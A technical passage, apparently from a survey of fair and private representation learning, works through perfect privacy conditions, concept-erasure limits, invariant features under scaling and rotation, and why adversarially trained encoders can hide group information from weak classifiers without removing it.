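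However, the deterministic code that indicates whether someone is in the middle band is nearly independent of the group. It outputs "yes" for 30% of group 0 and 40% of group 1, so an adversary who sees it can guess the group correctly 55% of the time. It leaks only 0.008 bits about the group and keeps 0.93 bits about savings. Removing those 0.008 bits lowers utility by a quarter of a bit, even with the best randomised code. Records with more possible values allow more codes that are nearly independent. With 20 values there are over half a million ways to split them into two sets, and some splits will probably have almost the same shares in both groups, but an exact match would still be a coincidence.

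More groups make the requirement harder to meet. Suppose the city branch has a third group, with shares of 30%, 40% and 30%. The middle band is now more common in one group than in the others, and the matrix has rank 3, so even a randomised code has to be constant. A developer who wants to hide several attributes at once faces the same problem, because every combination of them counts as a group. Two sexes and five racial categories make ten groups, and if a record has ten or fewer possible values, the code will usually have to be constant.

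### The same condition in privacy research

Privacy researchers study almost the same problem. In one of their examples, a person shares her film ratings to get recommendations but wants to keep her political views private. They say that Z achieves perfect privacy if it is independent of the private attribute and still carries some information about X.

The rank condition appears earlier in Berger and Yeung's *Multiterminal source encoding with encoder breakdown* (1989), which studies how to compress two correlated data sources when one encoder may fail. They call A weakly independent of X when the distributions P(a|x), one for each value of X, are linearly dependent. By Bayes' rule, the matrix of these distributions has the same rank as M, so group sizes affect how much a code can keep but not whether one exists. Asoodeh, Diaz and colleagues (2015), in *Information Extraction Under Privacy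 Constraints*, prove that perfect privacy is possible exactly when A is weakly independent of X. A two-valued record that is at all correlated with the attribute therefore forces collapse, however many groups there are.

*Principal Inertia Components and Applications* (Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2017) derives the condition using correlation. It assigns a score to each value of X and to each group, choosing the scores so that the two sets are as strongly correlated as possible. The square of that correlation is the largest principal inertia component. Each later component comes from repeating the search with scores that are uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. When there are at least as many groups as values of X, a non-constant independent code exists exactly when the smallest component is zero. The repayment record has only one component, the squared correlation between Y and A,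 which is 1/6 for groups of equal size.

Their proof constructs a code from a score f(x) that averages zero within every group. The code outputs 1 with probability ½ + εf(x), where ε is small enough to keep the probabilities between 0 and 1. At the rural branch, the scores are proportional to −2, 8 and −7, and the resulting code keeps about 0.56 of the possible 0.68 bits. Calmon and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee from this construction can be loose. Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, show how to find the best code in general. They list the mixes of values that leave the group probabilities unchanged and aren't blends of other such mixes. They then use a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, to find the best way to divide people among those mixes.

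When perfect privacy is impossible, one can still ask how little a code must leak. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, pose this as an optimisation problem, which they call the privacy funnel:

$$\min_{P(z\mid x)}\; I(Z;A)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(Z;X)\ge R.$$

The constraint makes the problem non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a local optimum. Makhdoumi and colleagues' greedy algorithm starts by outputting X itself, then repeatedly merges the two outputs whose merger removes the most information about A while keeping I(Z;X) above R. Merging produces only deterministic codes, so the algorithm could never find the randomised code that survives at the rural branch. They tested it on census data, hiding age and income while releasing age, sex and education. They also ran a version that chose the most revealing mergers,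 to show how much a badly chosen code might leak for the same I(Z;X).

Calmon and colleagues prove that the funnel lies between two straight lines:

$$\max\{0,\;R-H(X\mid A)\}\;\le\;\min I(Z;A)\;\le\;R\,\frac{I(X;A)}{H(X)}.$$

Revealing X for a random fraction of people and nothing for the rest reaches the upper line. If the bureau sees only repayment, this method leaks roughly 0.13 bits about the group for every bit it keeps.

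A representation can leak much less if it encodes several people together. A code that reports only whether exactly one of two borrowers repaid keeps roughly one bit of information about the pair and leaks 0.028 bits about their groups. Calmon and colleagues show that the lowest possible leak per bit is at most the smallest component raised to the power of the number of people, so at most 1/36 for two borrowers. Encoding people together doesn't help a bank that has to decide on each borrower separately.

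The rank condition assumes that X and A have finitely many values, and continuous data can behave differently. Rassouli and Gündüz prove that if X and A are jointly Gaussian with any nonzero correlation, any code computed from X alone that is independent of A is also independent of X. If age and income followed such a distribution, nothing computed from income alone could be both informative about income and independent of age. An encoder given both could avoid this by subtracting the part of income that age predicts.

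In another of their examples, X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group 0, and between 0 and 2 in group 1. The digits of X after the decimal point have the same distribution in both groups. An encoder can therefore output any number of these digits, revealing unlimited bits about X but none about the group.

### How much perfect erasure can keep

Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, apply this theory to concept erasure. They want representations that suit many later uses, so they measure utility by I(Z;X) instead of I(Z;Y). If Z is independent of A and the encoder sees only X, then

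$$I(Z;X)=I(Z;X\mid A)\le H(X\mid A).$$

A code reaches this ceiling exactly when H(X|Z,A) = 0, meaning that someone who knew both the code and the group could reconstruct the record. The best code keeps 0.88 bits at the city branch, where the ceiling is 1.49, and 0.68 bits at the rural branch, where the ceiling is 1.50. Both codes fall short because the encoder can't determine which group a low saver comes from.

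Chowdhury and colleagues assume that each value of X occurs in only one group, so X reveals A. They show that a deterministic code can then reach the ceiling only if the groups' distributions are permutations of one another, meaning they contain the same probabilities, perhaps in a different order. Their erasure function matches each value in one group with an equally probable value in every other group and gives matched values the same code.

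The city branch satisfies this condition. If the records also showed the group, the bureau could give one code to group 0's low savers and group 1's high savers, who each make up half of their group. Middle savers would get a second code and everybody else a third. These codes keep 1.49 bits about the full record, but a bank that received the first code couldn't tell whether the applicant had low or high savings. About savings alone, the codes keep 0.88 bits, no more than reporting only whether someone is a middle saver, and the other 0.60 bits help only someone who already knows the group.

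When all the values within each group are equally common, any one-to-one matching reaches the ceiling, even a random one. A high I(Z;X) therefore means that the code preserves many distinctions between people, but not necessarily the same distinctions in every group.

When the distributions aren't permutations, Chowdhury and colleagues choose a common distribution Q for the output and randomly assign each group's values to codes so that the codes follow Q. Each group's assignment is a coupling, a joint distribution of values and codes whose marginals are the group's distribution and Q. Every such coupling makes Z independent of A, but the one with the lowest joint entropy, called the minimum entropy coupling, keeps the most information. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, so they use a greedy algorithm that comes within 0.53 bits of the minimum.

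Suppose the rural branch's records also show the group, and let Q be group 1's distribution of 20%, 40% and 40%. Each band in group 1 gets its own code. In group 0, all the high savers get the 20% code. Four fifths of the low savers get one of the 40% codes, and the rest share the other with the middle savers. The encoding loses only the distinction between the low and middle savers who share a code. On average, it keeps 1.34 of the possible 1.50 bits.

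The best Q is hard to find because evaluating even one candidate requires a coupling for every group. Chowdhury and colleagues try each group's own distribution as Q and also use Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate. The groups' own distributions often worked better.

They also state that the ceiling is out of reach when the distributions are unequal. But their argument covers only deterministic codes, and this is a case where randomising removes the obstacle. Line up the people in each group from the lowest savings to the highest, in random order within each band, and start a new grade wherever the band changes in either group. At the rural branch this gives five grades:

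| Grade | Share of each group | Savings in group 0 | Savings in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | low | low |
| 2 | 30% | low | middle |
| 3 | 10% | middle | middle |
| 4 | 20% | middle | high |
| 5 | 20% | high | high |

Each grade is equally common in both groups, so the grade carries no information about A. The grade and the group together determine the savings band, so the code keeps the full 1.50 bits. It keeps 1.08 bits about savings alone. The same construction works for any finite distributions if the encoder knows the group.

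### Tests on synthetic data and text

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested their method, PEF, on artificial points in three dimensions. They gave each of two groups its own finite set of points and drew 10,000 samples per group. The two groups had equal distributions in some tests, either uniform or Gaussian, and unequal ones in others. To estimate I(Z;A) and I(Z;X), they trained classifiers to recover the group and the original point from the erased features. These estimates are lower bounds, like those from an adversary's loss.

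The earlier methods tended to fail in one of two ways. *LEACE* and INLP, the method of *Null It Out*, kept a lot of information about the original points but leaked a lot about the group, as expected of methods that defend only against linear adversaries. DCA, a solver for the privacy funnel, performed similarly. FaRM and KRaM, two nonlinear methods, removed information about the group much more thoroughly, but their features collapsed into a small region and lost much of the information about the original points. The paper's introduction goes further and describes existing methods as either leaking a significant amount or losing all utility.

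PEF reached the ceiling when the distributions were equal. When they were unequal, it still removed all the information about the group but kept less than the ceiling, and Bayesian optimisation improved the result slightly. PEF's construction guarantees independence whenever the distributions are known, so the removal doesn't depend on the classifiers being strong enough.

In real data the distributions aren't known, so Chowdhury and colleagues had to estimate them from samples. They erased gender from GloVe word vectors, and religion from what they call GPT-4 representations of online comments. Those representations came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Estimating the distributions means exact independence is no longer guaranteed, but PEF still leaked much less than every other method they tested. Its utility was similar to that of FaRM, KRaM and DCA, measured by how accurately a neural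 network could reconstruct the original vectors.

They then used the erased comments to predict toxicity. The predicted scores depended less on religion with PEF than with any other method, and the prediction error rose only slightly. Bayesian optimisation did not help here, which they attribute to the representations' 3,072 dimensions.

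## Groups that differ by a scaling or a rotation

When a record has only a few possible values, the rank of a matrix determines whether any information can survive. With continuous features, it depends on how the groups' distributions are related and on which functions the encoder can compute. The two examples below use invented data, and every number in them follows from the formula for the normal distribution. In both, the credit bureau records each applicant's income and savings, measured from the average and in comparable units. The two groups are the same size, and the encoder doesn't see which group an applicant belongs to.

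### Twice the spread

In group 0, income and savings are independent of each other and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In group 1, both are twice as spread out:

$$X\mid A=0\;\sim\;N(0,I),\qquad X\mid A=1\;\sim\;N(0,4I).$$

A linear encoder outputs weighted sums of the two numbers. A weighted sum w·x has mean 0 in both groups, but its standard deviation is |w| in group 0 and 2|w| in group 1, where |w| is the length of the weight vector. These are equal only if w is zero, so the only linear encoder with I(Z;A) = 0 outputs the same value for everybody. Randomising worked for the bureau's code at the rural branch, but adding random noise to a weighted sum doesn't help here, because it adds the same variance to both groups and their variances still differ.

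Many removal methods look for the direction in which the groups differ most and delete it. Here no such direction exists, because each group's data are spread the same way in every direction. An ideal adversary that sees any one weighted sum of the features, with |w| = 1, guesses group 1 when the sum is more than 1.36 away from zero, and it is right 66% of the time. An adversary that sees both features uses the radius |x|, the applicant's distance from the average. It guesses group 1 when the radius is above 1.92 and is right 74% of the time. The weighted sum gives about 0.13 bits of information about the group, and the radius gives about 0.25 bits. With ten features instead of two, a single sum would still allow 66% accuracy, but the radius would allow 93%. Testing features one at a time can therefore badly underestimate how much the features together reveal about the group.

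Both groups average (0, 0), so the data are already linearly guarded, and a linear adversary trained on a convex loss such as cross-entropy gains nothing from them. The *LEACE* eraser would return these data unchanged, since it removes only directions in which the features correlate with the attribute. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) criticises a common audit with the same weakness. The auditor trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the erased features and checks that its AUC is close to 0.5. On the data used to fit *LEACE*, the AUC is 0.5 by construction, so it does not measure leakage on new data. In the scaling example, every linear score would also have an AUC of 0.5 on new data.

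A linear score with a cutoff does treat the groups differently. If the bank lends to everyone whose income is more than 1.36 above average, it accepts 25% of group 1 and 9% of group 0. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Linear Guardedness and its Implications*, an earlier version of their paper on log-linear guardedness, prove that for groups of equal size, a linear classifier's acceptance rates can differ by at most twice the margin by which the best linear classifier beats chance at guessing the group. The best one here is right 58% of the time, 8 points better than chance, so the limit is 16 percentage points, which is the gap between this bank's acceptance rates.

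A nonlinear encoder can output x/|x|, which rescales each applicant's pair of numbers to length 1 and so keeps only the angle. Doubling both numbers doesn't change the angle, so it has the same distribution in both groups and is exactly independent of A. The angle shows in what way an applicant is unusual, such as having a high income but low savings, while the radius shows how unusual the applicant is.

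Suppose Y is whether an applicant's savings exceed their income. The angle determines this, so the nonlinear encoder loses no information about Y. A linear encoder could output savings minus income, which also determines Y but leaks 0.13 bits about the group. With an ideal adversary, once the penalty weight λ is above about 7.5, the linear encoder does better on the training objective by outputting a constant. Because the base rates are equal, this collapse is due only to the encoder being linear, not to the data.

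If Y is instead 1 when the radius is above 2 and 0 otherwise, the angle carries no information about it. Y is 1 for 14% of group 0 and 61% of group 1, and a bank that knows only the angle can do no better than predict 0 for everybody, which is right 63% of the time.

Other codes that are independent of A keep some information about the radius. For example, the encoder can output 1 for radii below 0.51 or between 2 and 2.67, and 0 otherwise. It then outputs 1 for 23% of each group, and this output predicts Y correctly 70% of the time. The predictions at small radii are deliberately wrong, because small radii are more common in group 0 and so balance the surplus of group 1 applicants at the larger radii. No representation computed from x alone and independent of A allows higher accuracy. If the encoder also received A as input, the difference in base rates would still limit accuracy to 76%.

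This balancing is possible because there are only two groups. If A were a continuous attribute that could scale the data by any positive factor, then by Basu's theorem any feature independent of A would also be independent of the radius.

### A quarter turn

For the rotation example, give incomes in group 0 a standard deviation of 2 and savings a standard deviation of 1, and reverse the two in group 1. All the means are still 0, and the covariance matrices are

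$$\Sigma_0=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

On a chart, group 0 is a cloud stretched along the income axis, and group 1 is the same cloud turned by 90 degrees. Income and savings each carry some information about the group. But income plus savings and income minus savings both have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5 in either group. Both are also normal with mean 0, so each is independent of A, and a linear encoder can output either one without revealing anything about A.

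The encoder can't output both the sum and the difference, because the correlation between them depends on the group. Their covariance equals the variance of income minus the variance of savings, which is 3 in group 0 and −3 in group 1, so their correlation is 0.6 in group 0 and −0.6 in group 1. An adversary that guesses group 0 whenever the sum and the difference have the same sign is right 70% of the time. A bank that lends only when both are positive accepts 35% of group 0 and 15% of group 1, even though an audit of each feature separately would find it independent of the group.

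Nonlinear encoders can keep more. They can output the radius, which has the same distribution in both groups because rotation doesn't change a point's distance from the centre. They can also output the sum of income and savings together with the absolute value of their difference. This pair has the same distribution in both groups too, because swapping income and savings turns group 0's distribution into group 1's and changes only the sign of the difference. The pair determines the radius and loses exactly one bit about each applicant, which is whether income or savings is larger.

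That bit may be the one the bank needs. If Y is again whether savings exceed income, the pair carries no information about Y, but the difference alone determines it. No independent representation can include both the pair and the difference, because together they would reveal the sum and the difference. So even an encoder that can compute any function has no single best independent representation until someone specifies the task.

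### How much a linear encoder can keep

Király, von Bünau and colleagues (2011), in *Algebraic Geometric Comparison of Probability Distributions*, study which linear projections give several datasets the same distribution. If one compares only means and covariances, a projection onto the direction v matches two groups when

$$v^\top(\mu_1-\mu_0)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad v^\top(\Sigma_1-\Sigma_0)\,v=0.$$

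Király and colleagues point out that the matching directions need not form a subspace, because a combination of two matching directions may not match. In the rotation example, the sum and the difference both match, but they add up to twice the income, which doesn't match. Several features match jointly only if every weighted sum of them matches.

For normal data with equal means, these conditions give the exact number of features that a linear encoder can keep. The eigenvectors of Σ₁ − Σ₀ are perpendicular directions, and along each of them group 1 has more variance than group 0, less, or the same. If there are p directions with more, q with less and n with the same, the best linear encoder keeps

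$$n+\min(p,q)$$

features. It combines each direction in which group 1 has more variance with one in which it has less, weighted so that the differences cancel. Any directions left over have nothing to cancel them. In the scaling example p = 2 and q = 0, so nothing survives. In the rotation example p = q = 1, so one feature does.

More groups make this harder. If the rotation example has a third group, with its cloud turned by 45 degrees instead of 90, the sum has a variance of 8 in that group and the difference has a variance of 2. Neither matches the variance of 5 in the other groups, so a linear encoder has to output a constant to be independent of the group. The radius is still independent of it.

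Newer concept-erasure methods compare more than the group means, and the two examples show where this can go wrong. *MANCE* (2026) first applies *LEACE*. To deal with unequal variances, it then deletes the two eigenvectors of the covariance difference whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. It deletes two in all 119 of its settings, on the grounds that the remaining eigenvectors describe noise. In the rotation example, this step would delete the whole plane, although the sum could have been kept. With ten features that all have twice the spread in group 1, every eigenvalue is the same size. Deleting two directions would lower an ideal adversary's accuracy only from 93% to 91%, and the method's later nonlinear stage would have to remove the remaining information about the label.

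*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a linear projection that brings the groups' whole distributions closer together. It measures their distance with maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that can detect differences beyond the mean. The method could find the sum in the rotation example. In the scaling example, all projections onto the same number of dimensions leave the same mismatch, so training cannot find a better one.

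In the scaling example, an encoder that knows the group could halve both numbers for everyone in group 1. This would make the groups identical and lose no other information. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) discusses a more general version of this method, quadratic LEACE, which applies a different transformation to each class to remove differences in covariance as well as in the mean. For normally distributed data, this makes the result exactly independent of the class. For images, it may add information about the class. Pixel values are bounded, so images lie within a cube, and each class's transformation turns that cube into a differently slanted box. A point's position can therefore reveal which transformation produced it.

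### Quantities that the transformations leave unchanged

A general rule explains why the angle survives a scaling and the radius survives a rotation. Suppose every group's distribution is a transformed copy of one common distribution. That is, X = g_A(X₀), where X₀ has the same distribution in every group and g_a is the transformation for group a. Let M be any function that these transformations leave unchanged:

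$$M(g_a(x))=M(x)\quad\text{for every }x\text{ and every }a.$$

Then M(X) is independent of A. The proof is one line. Within group a,

$$M(X)=M(g_a(X_0))=M(X_0),$$

and the distribution of M(X₀) doesn't depend on a.

The rule doesn't require normally distributed data or groups of equal size, and the transformation can vary from person to person. If one clinic's scanner rotates each image by a random angle and another clinic's never does, any quantity that rotation doesn't change is independent of the clinic, as long as the images would otherwise have had the same distribution.

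How much the rule can preserve depends on the set of transformations. Combining the transformations and their inverses in every possible way gives a group (in the mathematical sense). The orbit of x is the set of points that the group's transformations can reach from x. A maximal invariant is a function that has the same value throughout each orbit and different values on different orbits. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (2023) notes that every invariant function can be computed from a maximal one, so the rule can preserve at most a maximal invariant. *Non-Identifiability in Network Autoregressions* (2020) gives x/|x| as a maximal invariant for the set of all positive scalings and confirms that its distribution doesn't depend on the scale. For the set of all rotations, the radius is a maximal invariant.

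A smaller set of transformations leaves more unchanged. Doubling and halving are enough to relate the groups in the scaling example, and they turn a radius of 1.2 into 2.4, 4.8, 0.6 and so on. An encoder can therefore keep both the angle and the fractional part of log₂|x|, which is the same for all these radii. In the rotation example, a single swap relates the groups, and the encoder that uses this swap keeps more than the radius.

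The rule is sufficient for independence but not necessary. The code that predicted the radius with 70% accuracy is independent of the group, but doubling the radius can change its output, for example from 1 at a radius of 0.4 to 0 at 0.8.

### An invariant may be constant, useless or hard to learn

If the transformations can carry any point to any other, there is only one orbit, and every invariant function is constant. *A unified approach to marginal equivalence* (2014) notes this for one of its examples. The bureau would have the same problem if the groups could differ by any combination of a scaling and a rotation, since these can carry any applicant's record to any other, unless one of the two is exactly average. Some code might still be independent for a particular pair of groups, but the bureau wouldn't find it by following the rule.

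An invariant that does vary may be useless for the task. *Non-Identifiability in Network Autoregressions* gives an example from models of peer effects. Suppose a pupil's test result depends on the average result of their classmates with strength b, on an effect shared by the whole class, such as the teacher, and on random noise with standard deviation σ. Subtracting the class average from every result removes the shared effect completely. But if every class has m pupils, the distribution of what remains depends on b and σ only through

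$$\frac{\sigma}{1+b/(m-1)}.$$

In classes of 11, quantities unaffected by the shared class effect have the same distribution whether the peer effect is 0.5 and the noise σ is 1.05, or there is no peer effect and σ is 1. So a researcher who doesn't know σ can't estimate the peer effect from these quantities.

Finally, the encoder has to be able to compute the invariant, and it has to learn to do so during training. No linear encoder can compute x/|x|, but some neural networks already contain a similar operation. For example, the language models that *LEACE* was tested on rescale their features to a standard size before each block of layers, which would remove a pure difference in scale.

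Even if an encoder can compute the angle, adversarial training won't push it to do so unless the adversary can detect the leak. In the scaling example, a linear adversary's best loss is the same for the raw data as for the angle, so its gradient doesn't move the encoder from one to the other. A developer who knows how the groups are related can build the invariant in by hand, but on real data the relation is usually unknown. *LEACE* conjectures that stopping a general nonlinear adversary without destroying the data is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

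A more powerful adversary can have the same weakness if it is trained on the wrong loss. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, demonstrate this with artificial data. They draw four hidden numbers from a normal distribution and scale them. The input contains the cosine of each, plus a little noise. The protected attribute contains the sines of two of them and the cosines of the other two. For numbers in this range, the cosine determines a number's absolute value but not its sign, and changing the number's sign changes the sign of its sine. The best guess of the sine under squared error is therefore always 0, although the input almost exactly determines the sine's absolute value.

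An adversary trained on squared error cannot reduce its error by using those two inputs, however large its network, so the encoder gets no training signal to discard them. Every input depends on the attribute, so Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that a fully independent representation should contain nothing about X. The adversarial methods they tested with this loss did not reach independence at any of 100 penalty weights.

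Their own method uses kernel functions, a flexible class of nonlinear encoders for which they can calculate the best solution directly. It measures dependence by the covariance between each feature and functions of the attribute. They acknowledge that this captures every kind of dependence only if the features and those functions are approximately jointly normal, and that otherwise it detects only differences in the features' average. In their experiments, though, the measure approached zero along with more general measures. It would fail in the scaling example, where raw income and savings have the same average in both groups and so would count as perfectly independent of A.

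## Shrinking the features: how an encoder fools the adversary without removing anything

An encoder can raise the adversary's loss by shrinking the features it produces, without removing any information from them. An adversary that learns in small steps, or whose weights can't grow large, predicts the group less well from small features. But dividing everyone's features by a hundred removes no information, because anyone who knows the factor can multiply by it to recover the original values. The factor has to be the same for everyone, since doubling only one group's incomes and savings would make the two groups easier to tell apart.

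### Rescaling leaves the information unchanged

Let T be an invertible map, meaning one that never sends two different points to the same place, and let the encoder output T(Z) instead of Z. By the data-processing inequality, T(Z) carries no more information about A than Z does. But undoing the map recovers Z from T(Z), so Z can't carry more than T(Z) either:

$$I(Z;A)=I\big(T^{-1}(T(Z));A\big)\le I(T(Z);A)\le I(Z;A).$$

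The two ends are the same, so all three quantities are equal. Rotations are invertible, and so is multiplication by any number except zero, which sends every point to the same place. Hence

$$I(cZ;A)=\begin{cases}I(Z;A)&\text{if }c\neq0,\\0&\text{if }c=0.\end{cases}$$

The same argument works with Y or X in place of A, and it also applies to a whole network that never gives two different inputs the same features. With an ideal adversary and predictor, the encoder minimises λI(Z;A) − I(Z;Y). Neither term changes as c falls from 1 to 0.01 or to a billionth, but both jump to zero when c reaches zero. The gradient of the true objective with respect to c is therefore zero for every nonzero c, so it provides no incentive to shrink the features.

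### An adversary with limited weights

Real adversaries do give credit for shrinking. Let A be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the encoder output a single feature, z = c·A. For any positive c, the sign of z reveals A, so I(Z;A) is one bit. The adversary has one weight w and predicts

$$P(A=+1\mid z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-wz}}.$$

The adversary's loss falls as w grows, so if w can't exceed 5, its lowest loss is ln(1 + e^(−5c)). This is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

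| c | Adversary's loss (nats) | Information the loss suggests (bits) | True I(Z;A) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.668 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

At c = 0.01 the adversary's loss is almost at the chance level of 0.693 nats, although the features have lost no information. The encoder's incentive to shrink them also grows as c falls. The loss rises by about 0.03 nats per unit decrease in c at c = 1, and by about 2.4 at c = 0.01.

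Few developers cap an adversary's weights explicitly, but weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and short training have a similar effect. A plain gradient step changes w by an amount proportional to c, so it changes wz by an amount proportional to c². At c = 0.01, the adversary's predictions improve about 10,000 times more slowly than at c = 1. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size to the gradient, reduce the slowdown to roughly a hundredfold.

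In this example the adversary still predicts everyone's group correctly, because only the sign of z matters, but it does so with low confidence. Adding a constant offset to z can also lower its accuracy. Suppose the encoder outputs 1 + 0.01A, so that z is 1.01 in one group and 0.99 in the other. With w = 5, the adversary has to subtract 5 from wz to separate the groups. If the number it subtracts is off by more than 0.05, it predicts the same group for everyone and is right half the time. Subtracting the mean of z and dividing by its standard deviation turns the two values back into +1 and −1.

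### When noise makes scale matter

Shrinking does remove information if noise of a fixed size is added afterwards. If normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to z = c·A, I(Z;A) is almost exactly one bit at c = 1, about 0.49 bits at c = 0.1 and 0.007 bits at c = 0.01. Computer rounding doesn't add this kind of noise, because 32-bit floating-point numbers keep about seven significant digits however small they are.

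Noise hides everything encoded along the same direction, including what the predictor needs. Suppose the credit bureau sends the repayment record as +c for a repayer and −c for a defaulter, with the same noise, and the base rates are again 20% and 60%. Without noise, this feature carries 0.97 bits about repayment and 0.125 bits about the group. With noise and c = 0.01, it carries about 0.007 bits about repayment and 0.001 about the group. The noisy feature therefore leaks about 0.17 bits about the group for every bit it keeps about repayment, which is worse than the 0.13 leaked by sending exact records for a random few borrowers.

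An encoder with several features can shrink only the ones that reveal the group. This has little effect on predicting Y when the information about Y lies in other directions, but when base rates differ between groups, information about Y can never be entirely separate from information about the group.

### From information to acceptance rates

An underestimate of I(Z;A) matters because the true value limits how differently any later decision rule can treat the groups. Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, prove that

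$$I(Z;A)\ \ge\ (1-\pi)\,f(\pi\Delta)+\pi\,f\big((1-\pi)\Delta\big).$$

Here π is the share of people in group 1, Δ is the demographic parity gap (the difference between the groups' acceptance rates), and the information is in nats. The function f is

$$f(V)=\max\Big\{\ln(2+V)-\ln(2-V)-\tfrac{2V}{V+2},\ \ \tfrac12V^2\big(1+\tfrac1{18}V^2+\tfrac1{144}V^4\big)\Big\}.$$

The proof first bounds the gap Δ in acceptance rates. A group's acceptance rate is the average of P(accept|z) over its distribution of z, so Δ can't exceed V, the integral of the absolute difference between the two groups' densities. I(Z;A) is a weighted average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each group's distribution to the overall distribution. Because the overall distribution is a mixture of the two, its distance is πV from group 0 and (1 − π)V from group 1. Each divergence is at least f of the corresponding distance,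 by a 1975 inequality. Since f is increasing, the bound still holds when Δ replaces V, which gives the result. With more than two groups, I(Z;A) is at least f(αΔ), where α is the smallest group's share and Δ is the largest gap between any two groups.

For small gaps the bound is close to π(1 − π)Δ²/2. If the groups are the same size and Z carries 0.01 bits of information about group membership, the acceptance rates can differ by at most 24 percentage points. The first step of the proof is looser than necessary, because P(accept|z) lies between 0 and 1 and so Δ can't exceed half of V. Using this tighter limit on Δ reduces the maximum gap to 12 points, the same as in McNamara and colleagues' theorem. The limits are weaker when one group is small. If group 1 is 10% of the population, 0.01 bits allows a gap of 39 points by the published bound, or 20 by the tighter one.

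All of this holds for the true I(Z;A), which an adversary can only underestimate. At c = 0.01, the capped adversary's loss gives an estimate of 0.04 bits. If that were the true value, the published bound would limit the gap to 44 points, but a bank that accepts everyone with a positive z accepts all of one group and none of the other, a gap of 100 points. Gupta and colleagues point out that the underestimate can be arbitrarily bad when the set of adversaries is restricted. Most methods also give the adversary only one or a few training steps for each step of the encoder.

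### What a fresh classifier recovers

If an adversary is at chance only because it has fallen behind the encoder, a new classifier trained on the finished features should do better. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on tweets. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, as the encoder. Its task was to predict either which kind of emoji a tweet had contained, happy or unhappy, or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. The protected attributes were race (inferred from dialect), gender and age. Each was evenly split, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. After adversarial training, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the "attacker", with the same architecture as the adversary and on the same tweets.

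| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's accuracy had been around 50% in every case. On 166,000 new tweets, the attacker predicted race on the emoji task with even higher accuracy, 59.7%. So adversarial training had removed some of the information, but much less than one would infer from the adversary's accuracy.

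The adversary and the attacker had the same architecture, so a difference in size can't explain the gap. One difference is that the attacker learned from features that had stopped changing. Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether the attributes had been removed only from the training tweets, and found that attackers could recover them there too. To locate the leak, they combined the word vectors of one encoder with the recurrent part of another. The attacker was 67.8% accurate with a leaky recurrent part and well-guarded word vectors, and 59.3% accurate with the opposite combination. The tweets that attackers consistently got right contained rarer words. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that the vectors of rare words had received too few updates to lose their link with one group. Their experiments don't show whether any features had shrunk.

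Gupta and colleagues used census data to examine two adversarial methods whose developers had reported near-perfect removal of sex with hardly any loss of accuracy. MaxEnt-ARL trains the encoder to make the adversary's predictions as uncertain as possible. Adversarial Forgetting learns a mask that blocks parts of the representation. When they trained a classifier like the original adversary on the finished features, it could not predict sex at all. After they applied standard scaling, which subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, a classifier of the same kind could predict sex easily.

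Standard scaling is a routine step before training a classifier, so this could happen without any intention to discriminate. Scaling is also invertible as long as no feature is constant, so it can't have added information about sex. Some of these representations led to larger gaps between predictions for men and women than a network trained with no fairness constraint did. A few models trained with Madras and colleagues' method had small gaps when the later classifier was logistic regression or a support vector machine, but neural networks and random forests made unfair predictions from the same features.

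The encoders had probably made sex hard to extract in other ways besides shrinking the features. Gupta and colleagues standardised the adversary's inputs during training using batch normalisation, which standardises values within each batch of examples. This should have prevented the problem if scale were the only cause, but the results hardly changed.

### Other measures of dependence

As the example with sines and cosines showed, an adversary trained on squared error can miss information however large its network. It does best by predicting the average of A given Z, and its remaining error is

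$$\operatorname{Var}(A)-\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[A\mid Z]\big).$$

The encoder maximises this error exactly when the average of A is the same for every value of Z. Sadeghi and colleagues prove that maximising a squared-error adversary's error guarantees only this property, called mean independence. If A is coded as 0 or 1, its average is the probability that A is 1, so mean independence is the same as full independence. With more than two values, mean independence is weaker. Suppose three equally common age bands are coded as −1, 0 and 1, and Z is the absolute value of the code. The average code is 0 for every value of Z, so the adversary can do no better than always predicting 0. Yet Z still reveals whether someone is in the middle band, and this accounts for 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of information in A. Giving each band its own 0-or-1 variable would fix the problem in this example.

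Some methods replace the adversary with a formula for dependence. A common choice, which researchers also use to erase attributes from language models, is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,A)=\sum_{\alpha}\sum_{\beta}\operatorname{Cov}^2\big(\alpha(Z),\beta(A)\big),$$

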